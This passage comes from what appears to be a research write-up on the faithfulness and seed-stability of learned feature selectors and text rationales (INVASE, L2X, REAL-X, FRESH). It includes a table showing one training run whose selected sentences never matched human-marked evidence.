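Retraining doesn't expose every kind of encoding, though. Two runs could easily both learn a selector that shows only the active coin and omits the switch $x_3$, and their explanations would then be identical. Conversely, a selector that doesn't encode may still be unstable when two features carry the same information, because either is a valid choice.

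REAL-X should have an advantage here because its predictor trains on random masks, which prevents it from learning an arbitrary code with the selector. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ and the penalty is small enough, the best mask for the coins is the same pair in every run.

### Learned selection with different seeds

The best evidence on real selectors comes from text classification, where researchers call the selected words or sentences a rationale. The standard design trains a selector and a predictor together, as INVASE does. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, describe this joint training as highly variable and sensitive to hyperparameters.

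Their alternative, FRESH, combines the two families. It trains an ordinary classifier, scores the words with gradients or attention weights, keeps the highest-scoring words, and trains a new predictor on those alone. The selection never adapts to the new predictor, so training can't produce a code shared between them. But the selected words depend on the first classifier's gradients, which can change with its seed. Jain and colleagues report how much predictive performance varies over five seeds, but they don't report how much the selected words vary.

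The model in *Why do you think that?* (2020) answers questions about a paragraph after selecting a single sentence from it, and is trained without labels showing which sentences contain the evidence. The table compares three training runs of this model, each with a different random seed, with three ordinary models that read the whole paragraph. Precision is the share of selected sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence.

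| Run | Accuracy, whole paragraph | Accuracy, one sentence | Precision of the selected sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 69.9% | 53.1% |
| 2 | 68.4% | 61.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 65.5% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

In its second run, the selector never chose a sentence that the annotators had marked, yet the model still answered 61.3% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was a few points lower, but someone who had trained only that model would have seen no sign that the explanations were useless.

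The other two runs have similar precision, but they may not have selected the same sentences. The questions that both runs got right could make up 51% of the total or as little as 4% without changing either average. Tan's experiment with L2X also doesn't show how many pixels the masks shared between runs, although the wide spread of its post-hoc accuracy on birds and trucks suggests that the masks changed a great deal.

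A short literature search found no study that compares the masks L2X, INVASE or REAL-X produces for the same inputs when trained with different seeds, and none that retrains both a learned selector and a gradient method on the same data. Two papers from 2025 repeated the training but did not measure whether the explanations of the same input agreed between runs. *CASE* (2025) trained an image classifier with five seeds and found that its saliency maps distinguished between classes in every run, which can happen even if the maps of one image differ between runs. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) trained text classifiers with three seeds and compared the labels they predicted, not the words they relied on.
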